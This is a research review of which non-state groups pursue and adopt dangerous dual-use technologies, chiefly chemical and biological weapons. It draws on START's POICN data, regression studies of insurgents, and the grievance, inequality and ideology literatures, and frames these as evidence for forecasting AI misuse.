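# Which Non-State Groups Adopt Dangerous Dual-Use Technologies, and What This Implies for Forecasting AI Misuse

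## What counts as adoption and how studies measure it

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also be used to cause serious harm. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and has been used as a weapon. A small drone can survey a field or drop a grenade, and the software a company uses to find weak points in its own network works equally well on somebody else's. Capable AI models are also dual-use. Non-state groups, meaning organisations outside government that use or threaten violence or crime, are surrounded by such technologies but mostly keep fighting with guns and explosives. A few go to great trouble to obtain armed drones, serious cyber tools, or unconventional weapons, a term that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

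Terrorism researchers have long asked why a few groups adopt dangerous dual-use technologies and the rest do not. The question now also matters for forecasting AI misuse, because misuse of capable models has a short history and forecasts of which groups will attempt it have to rely on what groups did with earlier technologies. Much of the statistical work concerns unconventional weapons, where the difficulties of defining and measuring adoption are clear.

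Writers on the subject usually offer four explanations for adoption. Grievance, a group's sense that a state, another group or society has treated it unjustly, may make extreme means seem deserved. Horizontal inequality, which is inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups rather than individuals, may supply both the grievance and the recruits. An ideology may sanctify mass killing, or at least lift the taboo on poison. A group's organisational capacity (the people, money, skills, safe space and internal coordination it can put into a project) may determine whether it adopts a technology, regardless of what it wants. Statistical studies suggest a fifth explanation, alliance ties, the working links through which non-state groups share training, materials and ideas.

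These are mostly structural conditions, meaning lasting features of a group or its surroundings, but individual leaders' decisions matter too. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy, rates the influences that push a group to choose chemical weapons over other unconventional weapons. It gives the highest rating to a commander's personal fascination with chemicals, an ideology that specifically involves chemical weapons, and a belief that an enemy has already used them on the group's own people. A background in chemistry among the leaders gets only the lowest positive rating. These ratings are rough expert judgements. Still, data on national wealth or group size don't capture influences such as a commander's fascination, which limits how much any study of structural conditions can explain.

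### From interest to adoption

Pursuit is a serious attempt to obtain a technology, use is employing it at least once, and adoption is making it a regular part of operations. The main database on unconventional weapons, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), draws similar distinctions. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, built the database. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), who worked on it, separate plots and pursuit from possession, and possession from use. A lower category, "protoplots", covers signs of interest that never became a defined plan, such as a weapons manual found in a hideout or the hiring of a scientist with relevant expertise. For chemical weapons, the coders recorded only 11 protoplots, compared with about 400 incidents that went further.

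Few organisations that pursue chemical weapons go on to use them repeatedly. Using POICN data, the National Academies counted 78 identified organisations that pursued chemical weapons between 1990 and 2020, and 28 that used them. Only eight of the 28 have six or more recorded uses; the ninth, the Animal Liberation Front, has two. Five organisations account for 100 of the roughly 200 recorded uses: Islamic State with 31, the East Turkistan Liberation Organization with 21, the Taliban with 17, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo with 16 and the Khmer Rouge with 15. If adoption means six or more uses, the number of adopters is about a tenth of the number of pursuers. Even that definition is generous, because it includes the Colombian guerrillas of the FARC, whose six uses in thirty years were hardly routine.

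In most of the chemical cases, the perpetrators obtained an agent and produced a weapon, usually a crude one. Failure to make a weapon therefore explains less of the difference between habitual users and other groups than one might expect. The difference must depend partly on whether the weapon was worth the trouble, which a count of attempts does not measure.

### Turning to violence and choosing a weapon

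Writers often explain which violent groups adopt a given technology by citing evidence that bears only on why people turn to violence, which is a separate question.

The National Academies describe the choice of an unconventional weapon as a sequence of decisions by an actor who already wants to use violence. The actor first decides whether to keep to familiar methods or try something new, and in the great majority of cases keeps to familiar methods. An actor who wants novelty can use existing tools in a new way, as the attackers of 11 September 2001 did with airliners, organise differently, or seek an unconventional weapon. Only an actor who takes the last option then chooses between chemical, biological and other kinds. At every step there are reasons to continue and reasons to stop. Unconventional weapons can bring publicity and fear out of proportion to the damage, and they can raise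 a faction's standing in a leadership struggle or against rival groups. But ordinary weapons are usually sufficient, and a long technical project diverts people and money from the fighting. Supporters may also find poison repugnant, the enemy may retaliate, and the material may kill whoever handles it.

A cause can strongly influence whether a group turns to violence but have no effect on which weapons it seeks. Suppose that political exclusion drove every rebellion. Every rebel group in a sample would then have experienced exclusion, whether or not it sought chemical weapons, so a researcher could not use exclusion to tell which groups sought them. The same caution applies to any finding about individuals who radicalise. Such a finding concerns how people become violent actors, and is of little help in predicting which of them will try an unfamiliar tool.

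Plotters also switch back and forth between weapons while still intending to kill. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, the most recent account of the START databases, counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned. At least 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In 2017, a Sydney cell taking direction from Islamic State planned a chemical attack, gave it up to try to smuggle a bomb onto an aircraft, failed, and was working on the chemical plan again when the authorities stepped in.

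### The base rate

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined population. For unconventional weapons, the usual starting point is *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), which counts 517 recorded cases worldwide from 1990 to 2017, including 224 uses, or about 18 cases and eight uses a year. Binder and Ackerman built the database because most earlier scholarship relied on theory or a handful of famous episodes. According to START, some earlier lists covered only biological incidents over a few years, most treated every source as equally credible, and their compilers made little effort to check whether an event had happened.

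POICN includes an event only if it was deliberate, involved violence (including damage to property) or the plan or threat of it, and was the work of an individual or group independent of a state, although a state may have supplied training or materials. The database excludes purely criminal poisonings. Most of its 517 cases harmed nobody because it also counts plots and attempted purchases.

The database has since grown by 76 events to 593, covering the period up to 2024, and Binder classes 284 of them as attacks or attempted attacks. At least six of the added events must be older cases that researchers found late, because no year after 2017 has more than ten events and 2018 to 2024 can therefore account for at most 70. Chemical agents were involved in 77 per cent of all events and 83.5 per cent of attacks. Biological agents were involved in 28 attacks, and none since 2011 has involved a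 biological agent other than a toxin. Over 35 years, CBRN effects are known to have killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845. Both figures are undercounts because many reports give no casualty numbers.

These events increased rapidly in the early 1990s and have trended downward since about 2000, with peaks driven by particular organisations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. Because the rate in any given year depends heavily on whether one or two organisations like Aum Shinrikyo or Islamic State are active, the average of eight uses a year is a weak basis for predicting the next year.

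An event database contains only those who tried, so on its own it can't show how unusual pursuit is or what distinguishes the groups that pursue. That requires a list that also includes groups that never did. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) used such a list, covering every clearly bounded and lasting organisation that had fought a government, with at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year between 1998 and 2012. It matched these organisations to POICN, to a global database of terrorist attacks and to data on the countries where they were based.

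The political scientist Victor Asal later named the groups in his slides, *Identifying the Factors That Make Violent Organizations More Likely To Behave*. They list 23 insurgent organisations as having attacked, threatened or plotted with CBRN weapons in those years, and eight of them as having used such weapons. A later analysis of the same dataset covers 140 groups. If that is the denominator, about one insurgent group in six showed some CBRN activity over fifteen years and about one in seventeen used such a weapon, which is much more than "rare" suggests. But these organisations are large enough to fight a war, and the list includes groups that only made threats. It also counts the Salafist Group for Preaching and Fighting and al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb separately, although the second is the first under a new name. The rate is probably much lower for small terrorist cells, and nobody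 has a reliable count of those that never tried.

### A worked example: "Breaking taboos"

The later analysis, *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023, *Journal of Peace Research*), covers 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. An earlier study, *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer), had already linked pursuit to alliances. *Breaking taboos* follows groups over time and adds data on their behaviour to data on their characteristics and locations. Each observation is an organisation-year, meaning one group in one year, so the same group can appear up to fifteen times with different values.

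The outcome has only two values: in a given year a group pursued unconventional weapons or it did not. Logistic regression is the standard tool for outcomes of this type. An ordinary straight-line model could return a probability below zero or above one, so logistic regression works with the odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If p is the probability of pursuit, the model is

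log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a measured factor, such as the number of allies, and each b is a weight that the computer chooses so that the model fits the observed cases as closely as possible. A positive weight means that pursuit becomes more likely as the factor rises and the others stay fixed. Since weights on a logarithmic scale mean little to most readers, researchers convert them back into predicted probabilities. They fix the other factors at some typical value, move one from its minimum to its maximum, and report how far p travels.

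| Factor | Predicted probability of pursuit |
|---|---|
| Number of allies | Rises by roughly 23 to 26 points from minimum to maximum |
| Wealth of the host country | Rises by roughly 23 to 26 points from minimum to maximum |
| Battle deaths | Rises by roughly 23 to 26 points from minimum to maximum |
| Attack on a heritage site | Rises from under 1% to almost 6% for a group with no allies |
| Size, age, control of territory, state repression, religious ideology | No effect |

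The finding on heritage attacks is new. Asal and colleagues argue that a group that attacks a cultural site shows it is willing to break accepted norms to shock people, and that this willingness extends to weapons most fighters consider unacceptable. On this view, unconventional weapons are part of a wider strategy to spread mass fear. The null result for religious ideology goes against a long tradition in the field. *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism* (McCann, 2021) tests the same question on different data.

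The article's central prediction is that a group with no allies that has not attacked a heritage site has a probability of pursuit under 1 per cent. The probability rises to almost 6 per cent if the group has attacked such a site, and to nearly 50 per cent if it also has more than ten allies.

A probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, 6 per cent means about 1 to 16, and 50 per cent means even odds. The heritage attack therefore multiplies the odds by at least six, and having more than ten allies multiplies them by about sixteen. If the two effects add on the log-odds scale, as they do in the basic form of the model, a group with more than ten allies and no heritage attack would have a probability of at most about 14 per cent. The same allies add about 44 percentage points to the forecast for a group with a heritage attack, but no more than 13 for a group without one. So a phrase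 such as "alliances raise the risk by 25 points" has no meaning unless we know the group's starting risk. Nearly all groups start close to zero, where even a large multiplier leaves pursuit unlikely.

The main weakness is that the heritage variable is based on only 11 organisation-years, from eight groups. With 140 groups and fifteen years, there could be at most 2,100 organisation-years, so the estimate depends on about one in two hundred of them, perhaps somewhat more because many groups were not active throughout. It also depends on how many of the eleven show pursuit. If four did, the raw rate would be 36 per cent, and coding one case differently would change it to 27 or 45 per cent. The eleven are not independent either, because some come from the same group in different years, with the same leaders and the same war. The figure of nearly 50 per cent is even less reliable, because it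 describes groups that have both a heritage attack and more than ten allies, and at most eight groups could qualify.

The results for alliances and lethality have better support. Asal's earlier analysis of insurgents in the same period also linked pursuit to lethality, alliances and being based in a wealthy country, and no other factor moved the probability by more than three points. However, the two models use largely the same data, so their agreement is not a replication. The agreement also concerns only pursuit. In START's summary of the 2015 work, *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit*, the researchers cautioned that the three factors did not necessarily bear on a group's ability to acquire a weapon.

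### Secrecy, uneven reporting and small numbers

Groups hide their weapons projects, so outside researchers see only those that come to light. START's coders use only public sources, without interviews or restricted government files. They learn of a plot if police break it up, a court hears it, a journalist uncovers it or the attack takes place. A plot that the plotters dropped may leave no trace. Binder thinks it possible that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons and given up, though nobody has demonstrated this. If so, pursuit is more common than the data suggest, and a smaller share of pursuers go on to use the weapons.

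The amount of information made public also varies by country. The United States has 125 of the 593 events, more than any other country, and 49 of them (39 per cent) were attacks, compared with 42 of 52 (81 per cent) in Iraq and 16 of 19 (84 per cent) in Cambodia. American police may well stop more plots, but American courts also publish their cases, whereas a failed plot in a war zone seldom produces a case file. Binder attributes the large number of Americans in START's companion database of individuals mainly to the openness of the US justice system.

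Reporting bias gives reason to doubt one of the three strong results in "Breaking taboos", the link between host-country wealth and pursuit. Wealthy countries tend to have a free press, working courts and well-funded police, all of which make pursuit more likely to be discovered and recorded. In Asal's earlier analysis, wealth raised the probability that a group would seek a CBRN capability but had no effect on actual use. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because people notice attacks almost anywhere but discover plots only where someone is looking. The pattern could also arise because rich countries offer laboratories, suppliers and educated recruits, which encourage attempts that then fail. The existing data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results for alliances and lethality have the same problem to a lesser degree, since intelligence services watch deadly and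 well-connected groups most closely.

Governments can distort the record in the other direction. Of the 24 cases the Chinese authorities reported from 1990 to 2024, 22 were events they attributed to a single group in 1998. Those reports very probably explain why the East Turkistan Liberation Organization ranks second in the world by number of chemical uses, ahead of the Taliban and Aum Shinrikyo. Studies that compare groups also have to leave out attacks whose perpetrators remain unidentified. The National Academies count 58 such chemical uses, more than a quarter of the total.

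The small number of cases also creates a statistical problem. King and Zeng (2001) showed that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, which they defined as outcomes dozens to thousands of times scarcer than their absence, and they proposed corrections. Allison's *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012) later corrected a common misreading by explaining that the problem comes from a small absolute number of the scarcer outcome, not from rarity itself. Twenty events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be fine, although the rate is the same. Research on CBRN pursuit resembles the smaller sample, and researchers cannot collect more cases at will because only so many have occurred.

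With only a couple of dozen pursuing groups, the effect of a moderately important factor can easily be indistinguishable from chance. The null results for size, age, territory, repression and religious ideology are therefore stronger evidence against very large effects than against modest ones. They also hold only within the sample, where every group had already survived long enough and grown strong enough to fight a government, so the smallest and weakest organisations are missing.

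The choice of sample matters as much as its size. Insurgents are a sensible population to study, since at least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's data happened during an active insurgency. But "Breaking taboos" uses data that end in 2012, before Islamic State's chemical campaign, and its threshold of battle deaths excludes lone individuals and organisations like Aum Shinrikyo, which never fought a war. START's database of individual perpetrators includes 12 people who each carried out a plot that killed five or more, with 203 deaths in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

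## Grievance and inequality

Grievance-based explanations of political violence usually rely on measurable conditions such as poverty, income inequality or discrimination. Grievance itself is a perception, and people in the same circumstances can disagree about whether anyone has wronged them. Most of the statistical evidence therefore concerns conditions that might produce grievance, and the results depend heavily on which condition researchers measure.

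### Relative deprivation and two kinds of inequality

The political scientist Ted Gurr set out the psychological version of the argument in his 1970 theory of relative deprivation. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) summarises it as the claim that collective violence is a reaction to frustrated aspirations, usually material ones. Deprivation in this sense can grow while a country gets richer, because people compare what they have with what they hoped for, and hopes can rise faster than incomes. A graduate who drives a taxi may feel more deprived than a farmer who never expected to leave the land.

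Researchers usually measure inequality between individuals, or vertical inequality, with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Horizontal inequality is the gap between groups, so it needs a different measure. Cederman and colleagues adopt the economist Frances Stewart's definition, which includes political power, social standing and cultural recognition as well as wealth. A prosperous minority with no say in government therefore counts as disadvantaged.

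A country can score low on one kind of inequality and high on the other. For example, two imaginary countries each have 100 people, 90 in the majority and 10 in the minority.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes in the majority | All earn 100 | Half earn 20, half earn 180 |
| Incomes in the minority | All earn 25 | Half earn 20, half earn 180 |
| National average | 92.5 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.40 |
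| National average divided by the minority's average | 3.7 | 1.0 |

When there are only two income levels, the Gini coefficient equals the poorer people's share of the population minus their share of income. In country A, the poor are 10 per cent of the population and receive 2.7 per cent of the income, so the coefficient is 0.07, far below that of any real country. But all the poor belong to the minority. Country B's coefficient is typical of real countries, and its minority does exactly as well as its majority. A researcher who used the Gini coefficient to look for ethnic resentment would wrongly choose country B over country A.

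Russia resembles country A. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) uses Russia as an example of a country where incomes look fairly equal overall but some ethnic minorities are much poorer than average.

### The civil-war debate

*Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) makes the best-known case against grievance as an explanation for civil war. It compares rebellion to murder, which takes both a motive and an opportunity. The data cover 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 and 79 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year. One statistical model used measures of grievance: ethnic and religious divisions, lack of democracy, and unequal incomes or landholdings. A second used measures of opportunity, including exports of raw materials that rebels can seize or tax, low incomes and poor schooling that make recruits cheap, and mountains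 to hide in.

Collier and Hoeffler found that inequality had almost no value for predicting war. The average Gini coefficient was 0.410 before a war and 0.406 in periods of peace, and neither income nor land inequality had a significant effect in the regressions. Average income per head, by contrast, was $1,645 before a war and $4,219 otherwise. Lack of democracy raised the risk of war in the grievance model, but the effect disappeared when they combined that model with the opportunity model. Adding the grievance measures to the opportunity model did not significantly improve its fit.

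These results have less to do with motives than the article's title suggests. Collier and Hoeffler could not observe motives, and they concede that low income might itself be an economic grievance. They also found that the risk of war falls with the time since the last one, but this could be because weapons rust or because hatreds fade. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, a critique of the study, objects that they inferred how rebels behave from a correlation between war and commodity exports, with no evidence about actual rebels. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) nevertheless went further in the same direction, questioning whether motivation matters as much as earlier writers had assumed.

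*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002) reached a similar conclusion. It also covered 161 countries, but from 1945 to 1999 and with a lower threshold for counting a conflict as a war, 1,000 deaths over its whole course. The published version counts about 127 wars. After accounting for income, the paper found no greater risk in countries that were less democratic, that discriminated against minority languages or religions, or that had a high Gini coefficient, though Gini data were available for only 108 countries. Each $1,000 less in income per head was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a war starting in a given year. Fearon and Laitin interpreted low income mainly as a sign of weak police and armies, whereas Collier and Hoeffler had emphasised cheap recruits.

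Fearon and Laitin argue that grievances are too common to distinguish the countries that have civil wars from those that do not. They add that a small band with intense grievances can start an insurgency without broad popular support, since the active rebels in a war that kills thousands often number only in the hundreds or low thousands. This second point applies even more strongly to unconventional weapons, because a weapons project may involve only a few dozen people, and almost any country has a few dozen angry people.

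Cederman and colleagues replied that such studies had measured the wrong kind of inequality. They combined maps of ethnic settlement with estimates of local economic output to calculate each group's income relative to the national average. Between 1991 and 2005, groups much poorer than the average entered new civil wars more often, and so did much richer groups, such as the Slovenes and Croats in Yugoslavia. Members of a wealthy group may feel that they are subsidising everyone else.

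The measure of inequality is [log(g/G)]², where g is the group's income per head and G is the national average. Squaring the logarithm treats a group with half the average income the same as one with double. The estimated weight on this measure is 1.73, which implies that a group at half or double the average has about 2.3 times the odds of entering a war in a given year, compared with a group at the average. At a third or triple the average, the odds are about eight times as high. Exclusion from executive power separately multiplies the odds by about three.

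These multipliers apply to a low base rate of 42 outbreaks in 3,967 group-years, or about 1 per cent a year. The sample also excludes groups of fewer than 500,000 people, for which the economic maps are too coarse. When Cederman and colleagues included these groups, the multiplier for a group at a third of the average fell from eight to just over two. War can also impoverish a group, which would produce the same correlation, but the result held when they dropped every group that was already fighting in 1990, the year of the economic data.

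Buhaug and colleagues applied the idea to whole countries, which let them compare it directly with the older measures. Across 183 outbreaks from 1960 to 2005, the Gini coefficient again had no relationship with civil war overall, although it was related to non-ethnic wars. Separatist wars were more common in countries where the poorest ethnic group was far below the national average, and wars for control of the government were more common in countries that discriminated against a large ethnic group.

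They also tested whether group measures improve prediction. Using data up to 1999, they tried to identify which of 130 countries would have a new civil war in the following decade. Of these, 26 did. The model with the Gini coefficient and ethnic diversity flagged 14 countries, four of them correctly, while the model with group inequality flagged 17, eight of them correctly. This is a useful improvement, but the better model still missed 18 of the 26 countries, and more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

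### Poverty, education and terrorism

Terrorist groups are usually much smaller than rebel armies and can be more selective about recruits, so the civil-war findings may not apply to them. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) found little reason to expect aid and schooling to reduce terrorism, although many politicians and academics had called for them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper examined a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, in which most respondents at every level of education supported armed attacks on Israeli targets. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people with more than a secondary education and by 46 points among the illiterate.

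Evidence on who takes part is similar. An earlier version of the work, Krueger and Malečková's *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), reports that people above the poverty line, or with at least a secondary education, were more likely to take part in Hezbollah's militant activities in Lebanon. Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the West Bank in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations. Krueger and Malečková also reviewed research on hate crimes, which they regard as closely related to terrorism. Hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995 did not follow the unemployment rate. Neither did violence against foreigners across 543 German counties, once researchers accounted for whether a county was in the former East or the West.

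Studies of who belongs to a terrorist group do not separate who volunteers from whom the group accepts. Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates between 1996 and 1999. A Hamas leader told her that the group had far more volunteers for suicide missions than it could use. A group with that many volunteers can pick the educated ones, so poor people could be just as willing to join as anyone else and still be rare among the members.

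The relationship between terrorism and income may also be curved. *Income and Terrorism* (2021) covers 1,527 regions in 75 countries from 1970 to 2014. Terrorism increased with income up to about $12,800 per head and decreased above that level, and the peak varied with the attackers' ideology. Fitting a straight line to such a pattern can easily show no relationship. *Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism* also reports a curve and offers an explanation based on grievance, in which early economic development unsettles a society and gives excluded minorities a chance to mobilise.

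Discrimination has predicted terrorism better than poverty has, but researchers disagree about which kind matters. *Types of Minority Discrimination and Terrorism* (Piazza, 2012) compared countries by how they treated minorities in politics, economic life, religion and language. Only socioeconomic discrimination consistently predicted terrorist attacks. Piazza and S. W. Choi later found that the share of the population excluded from political power on ethnic grounds predicted domestic terrorism better than economic discrimination did (summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Minority Groups, Political Exclusion and Terrorism*). Governments that keep a minority out of office often keep it out of good jobs too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

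Some grievances are unrelated to a person's income. In *The Determinants of Domestic Right-Wing Terrorism in the USA*, Piazza (2015) studied American states from 1970 to 2011 and found more right-wing attacks when abortion rates rose, when more women entered paid work and when a Democrat was president. Poverty, the loss of manufacturing jobs and the farm crisis had no significant effect. Krueger and Malečková likewise attribute terrorism to political conditions and long-standing feelings of indignity. Their results count against poverty as a cause of terrorism but are consistent with grievance being one.

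### From grievance to technology

All of this evidence concerns violence in general. To reach a conclusion about weapons, someone who believes in grievance has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Grievance produces violent groups.
2. The more aggrieved a violent group is, the more destructive the means it wants.
3. Therefore grievance predicts which groups adopt dangerous technologies.

The first premise has reasonable support where the grievance comes from ethnic exclusion or discrimination, but much less where it comes from poverty. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that groups that want destructive means can usually get them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) expresses the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate and the severity. Grievance could plausibly increase the number of attempts,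 but it doesn't give a group technical skill, so the argument at best predicts which groups will seek destructive means.

The second premise is the weakest. "Breaking taboos" found more pursuit of unconventional weapons in wealthy host countries, the opposite of what one would expect if deprivation made groups want more destructive weapons. It also found no effect of state repression. McCann (2021), using a different dataset covering 1990 to 2016, found that a country's wealth and political system played almost no role. By contrast, low income is one of the best predictors of civil war. Poverty may help to start rebellions, but neither study suggests that it pushes rebels towards unconventional weapons.

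Uneven reporting and better access to laboratories could explain the link with wealth, but so could the way groups enter the data. A rich state with capable police will probably suppress most insurgent groups before they cause enough battle deaths to enter the sample of "Breaking taboos". Those that do enter it are likely to be unusually skilled or well supported, which could be why they pursue such weapons. If so, the host country's wealth indicates the strength of the surviving groups rather than their grievances.

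A defender of the second premise could reply that relative deprivation has little to do with national wealth, since a poor minority in a rich country may see more to resent than one in a poor country. This is reasonable, but it makes the premise almost untestable with existing data. Relative deprivation is compatible with pursuit in both rich and poor countries, so it can't predict pursuit in either until someone measures how aggrieved each group is.

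Strong grievances may also discourage a group from pursuing chemical or biological weapons. A movement that fights on behalf of an aggrieved community depends on it for shelter, money and recruits, so it has more to lose than other groups if using poison repels its supporters. Its fighters may also live among the people such a weapon would harm. A cult or small cell with no such community behind it has fewer of these worries. McCann's finding that pursuit was less common in ethnically diverse countries is consistent with this reasoning but is weak evidence for it, because a country's diversity doesn't show whom a particular group claims to represent.

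The content of a grievance may matter more than its intensity. The belief that an enemy has already used chemical weapons on the group's own people, which the National Academies rate so highly, gives the group a precedent and a justification for using them itself, while anger about unemployment or exclusion from government does not.

### Whether country averages can measure a group's grievance

Most of these tests assign a group the characteristics of the country where it operates, so two organisations in the same country in the same year receive identical scores for wealth, inequality and repression. Those scores cannot explain why one would seek chemical weapons and the other would not.

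The mismatch is worse for groups that operate across borders. Buhaug and colleagues use conflict data that classify the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a civil war over control of the US government. Among the countries that had a new war in the following decade, their group-inequality model had given the United States the lowest probability, 17 per cent. The low figure is unsurprising because al-Qaeda's grievances did not come from inequality between ethnic groups in America.

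Data on ethnic groups are an improvement but still have problems. The economic maps that Cederman and colleagues used cover only 1990 and show very little variation within Myanmar, where official statistics are poor and the real differences are large. They also record where wealth is produced, which is not necessarily where it ends up. The Ijaw in Nigeria appear among the richest groups because there is oil under their land, but losing that oil wealth is one of their main grievances. The maps can therefore badly misrepresent a particular group, but this problem doesn't explain the overall result, because removing oil from the figures strengthened the link between being a wealthy group and entering a war.

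A better test would compare organisations that speak for excluded ethnic groups with other organisations. Researchers have already matched many rebel organisations to the ethnic groups they claim to represent, and someone could combine those matches with records of CBRN pursuit. But the sample would be even smaller than in the existing studies, because some of the few organisations that showed any CBRN activity, such as al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, don't represent a single ethnic group.

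Even this test would measure a community's circumstances, not the feelings of the people who choose the weapons. Researchers could study what groups say about their grievances, but leaders have reasons to exaggerate. Krueger and Malečková discuss a model by the economist Edward Glaeser in which politicians spread hatred when it makes their policies more attractive, whether or not the stated reasons are true. In such cases the grievance is partly a product of the organisation, so researchers cannot treat it as an independent cause of what the organisation does.

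### Engineers among violent Islamists

Grievance and capacity are especially hard to separate when the same people have both. For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographical information on about 400 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of those whose university subject they could establish, about 44 per cent had studied engineering, far more than engineering's share of university students.

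Blocked careers are one possible explanation for the overrepresentation of engineers among militants. In several Muslim countries, engineering was a prestigious and demanding degree, but economies stagnated and many graduates could not find the jobs they had expected. This closely fits Gurr's definition of relative deprivation. Saudi Arabia offers some support for this explanation, because engineers had good prospects there and were not overrepresented among its militants.

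But engineers were also overrepresented among Islamist militants in Western countries, where their job prospects were generally better. Gambetta and Hertog therefore suggest that a preference for order and clear answers makes some engineers receptive to Islamist ideology. They think this preference and blocked careers together best explain the pattern.

They find two other explanations less convincing. Recruiters might have looked for people with technical skills, but violent left-wing groups also needed bombs and had hardly any engineers. Alternatively, a few early members might have been engineers by chance and recruited their friends. That could explain a cluster in one organisation, but it is less plausible for groups in many countries.

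If blocked careers explain much of why educated people join violent groups, the usual contrast between grievance and capacity is misleading. Someone with a good degree and no suitable job would have both a reason to join and skills the group could use. A statistical model that uses members' education to measure capacity would therefore overstate the effect of capacity, because education would also reflect grievance. Better jobs for graduates might reduce both the number of recruits and the skills available to violent groups.

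Gambetta and Hertog studied who joined these groups, not which technologies the groups pursued, so their work does not show whether any of this affects the choice of weapon. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups that have many engineers with similar groups that have few. They would also need to know the engineers' fields, since a civil engineering degree is little help with a nerve agent or a pathogen.

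## Ideology

Two movements with the same grievance can disagree about how much harm to do and by what means. Writers on unconventional weapons usually attribute this to ideology, but they use the word for at least three things: a goal that itself calls for mass harm, such as hastening the end of the world; a doctrine that permits means most people consider forbidden; and a cause's supporters, whose disapproval may restrain a group. A group can have one of these without the others, and database labels such as "religious" or "left-wing" don't measure any of them.

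### Goals, permission and constituencies

*Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) describes two American cases in which the group's goal was not what its ideology would suggest. R.I.S.E. was a group of college students, influenced by radical environmentalism and the drug culture, who in 1972 wanted to kill most of humanity to save nature and then repopulate the earth with a chosen few. They narrowed the target to five states around Chicago and abandoned the plan when outsiders discovered their microbial cultures. The Rajneeshees, an Indian religious cult living in Oregon, wanted to win a county election. In 1984 they contaminated restaurant food to keep other voters away from the polls, and 751 people fell ill, though none died.

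The religious group did all the harm, even though its goal was local and political while the secular group's was genocidal. Tucker's data, which run from 1960 to early 1999, include no other terrorist attack with a biological agent that caused casualties. A group can therefore use such an agent without aiming for mass harm, though its goal probably affects how much harm it attempts, since a cult trying to win an election gains nothing from a lethal epidemic. Wanting mass harm is also not enough to make a group use one. Kallenborn found that most radical environmentalists reject violence and that the fringe that wants mass killing is mostly constrained by a lack of capability.

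Comparing groups with similar ideologies helps show whether ideological permission matters. Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Popular Resistance Committees both fought Israel from the same territories and mixed nationalism with Islamism. Asal and colleagues note that they were also similar in size, yet only Islamic Jihad pursued unconventional weapons. It began in 2001 and later gave up. An ideology that hardly changes from year to year cannot explain why a group starts such a project and then drops it.

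*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Osama bin Laden called acquiring chemical, biological and nuclear weapons a "religious duty", and that in 2003 the cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a fatwa declaring their use legitimate. But bin Laden had already defended pursuing them in an interview published in January 1999, so the fatwa can't have caused al-Qaeda's interest. It may have reassured hesitant followers or encouraged sympathisers outside the organisation.

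Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000) explains why groups with concrete political aims have usually avoided chemical and biological weapons. Indiscriminate attacks repel supporters, may kill some of them, and may provoke a crackdown that destroys the group. Members who object on moral grounds may also defect and inform on the rest. The fear of losing supporters did not restrain Aum Shinrikyo, which had none outside its own ranks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine even though it needed the tolerance of the Sunni population it lived among. According to Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, the jihadists' chlorine bombings turned the Iraqi public further against them.

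The Iraqi case suggests that a constituency can punish a group for attacks it failed to deter. Recorded chemical attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq peaked in 2007 and then declined, which is consistent with its leaders having learned from the reaction. However, the group was also losing the war, so the decline may have had nothing to do with public opinion. The evidence that members restrain their own group is even weaker. Rajneeshees informed on each other only once the cult was collapsing.

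### The case for apocalyptic belief

After Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, many analysts argued that a new kind of terrorist had appeared. As Ackerman, Bale and colleagues summarise the argument, attacks had become deadlier and groups inspired by religious or apocalyptic doctrines felt less bound by taboos or practical worries, so these groups were more likely than their Cold War predecessors to use weapons of mass destruction. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* reports that people came to see mass-casualty attacks as inevitable and imminent.

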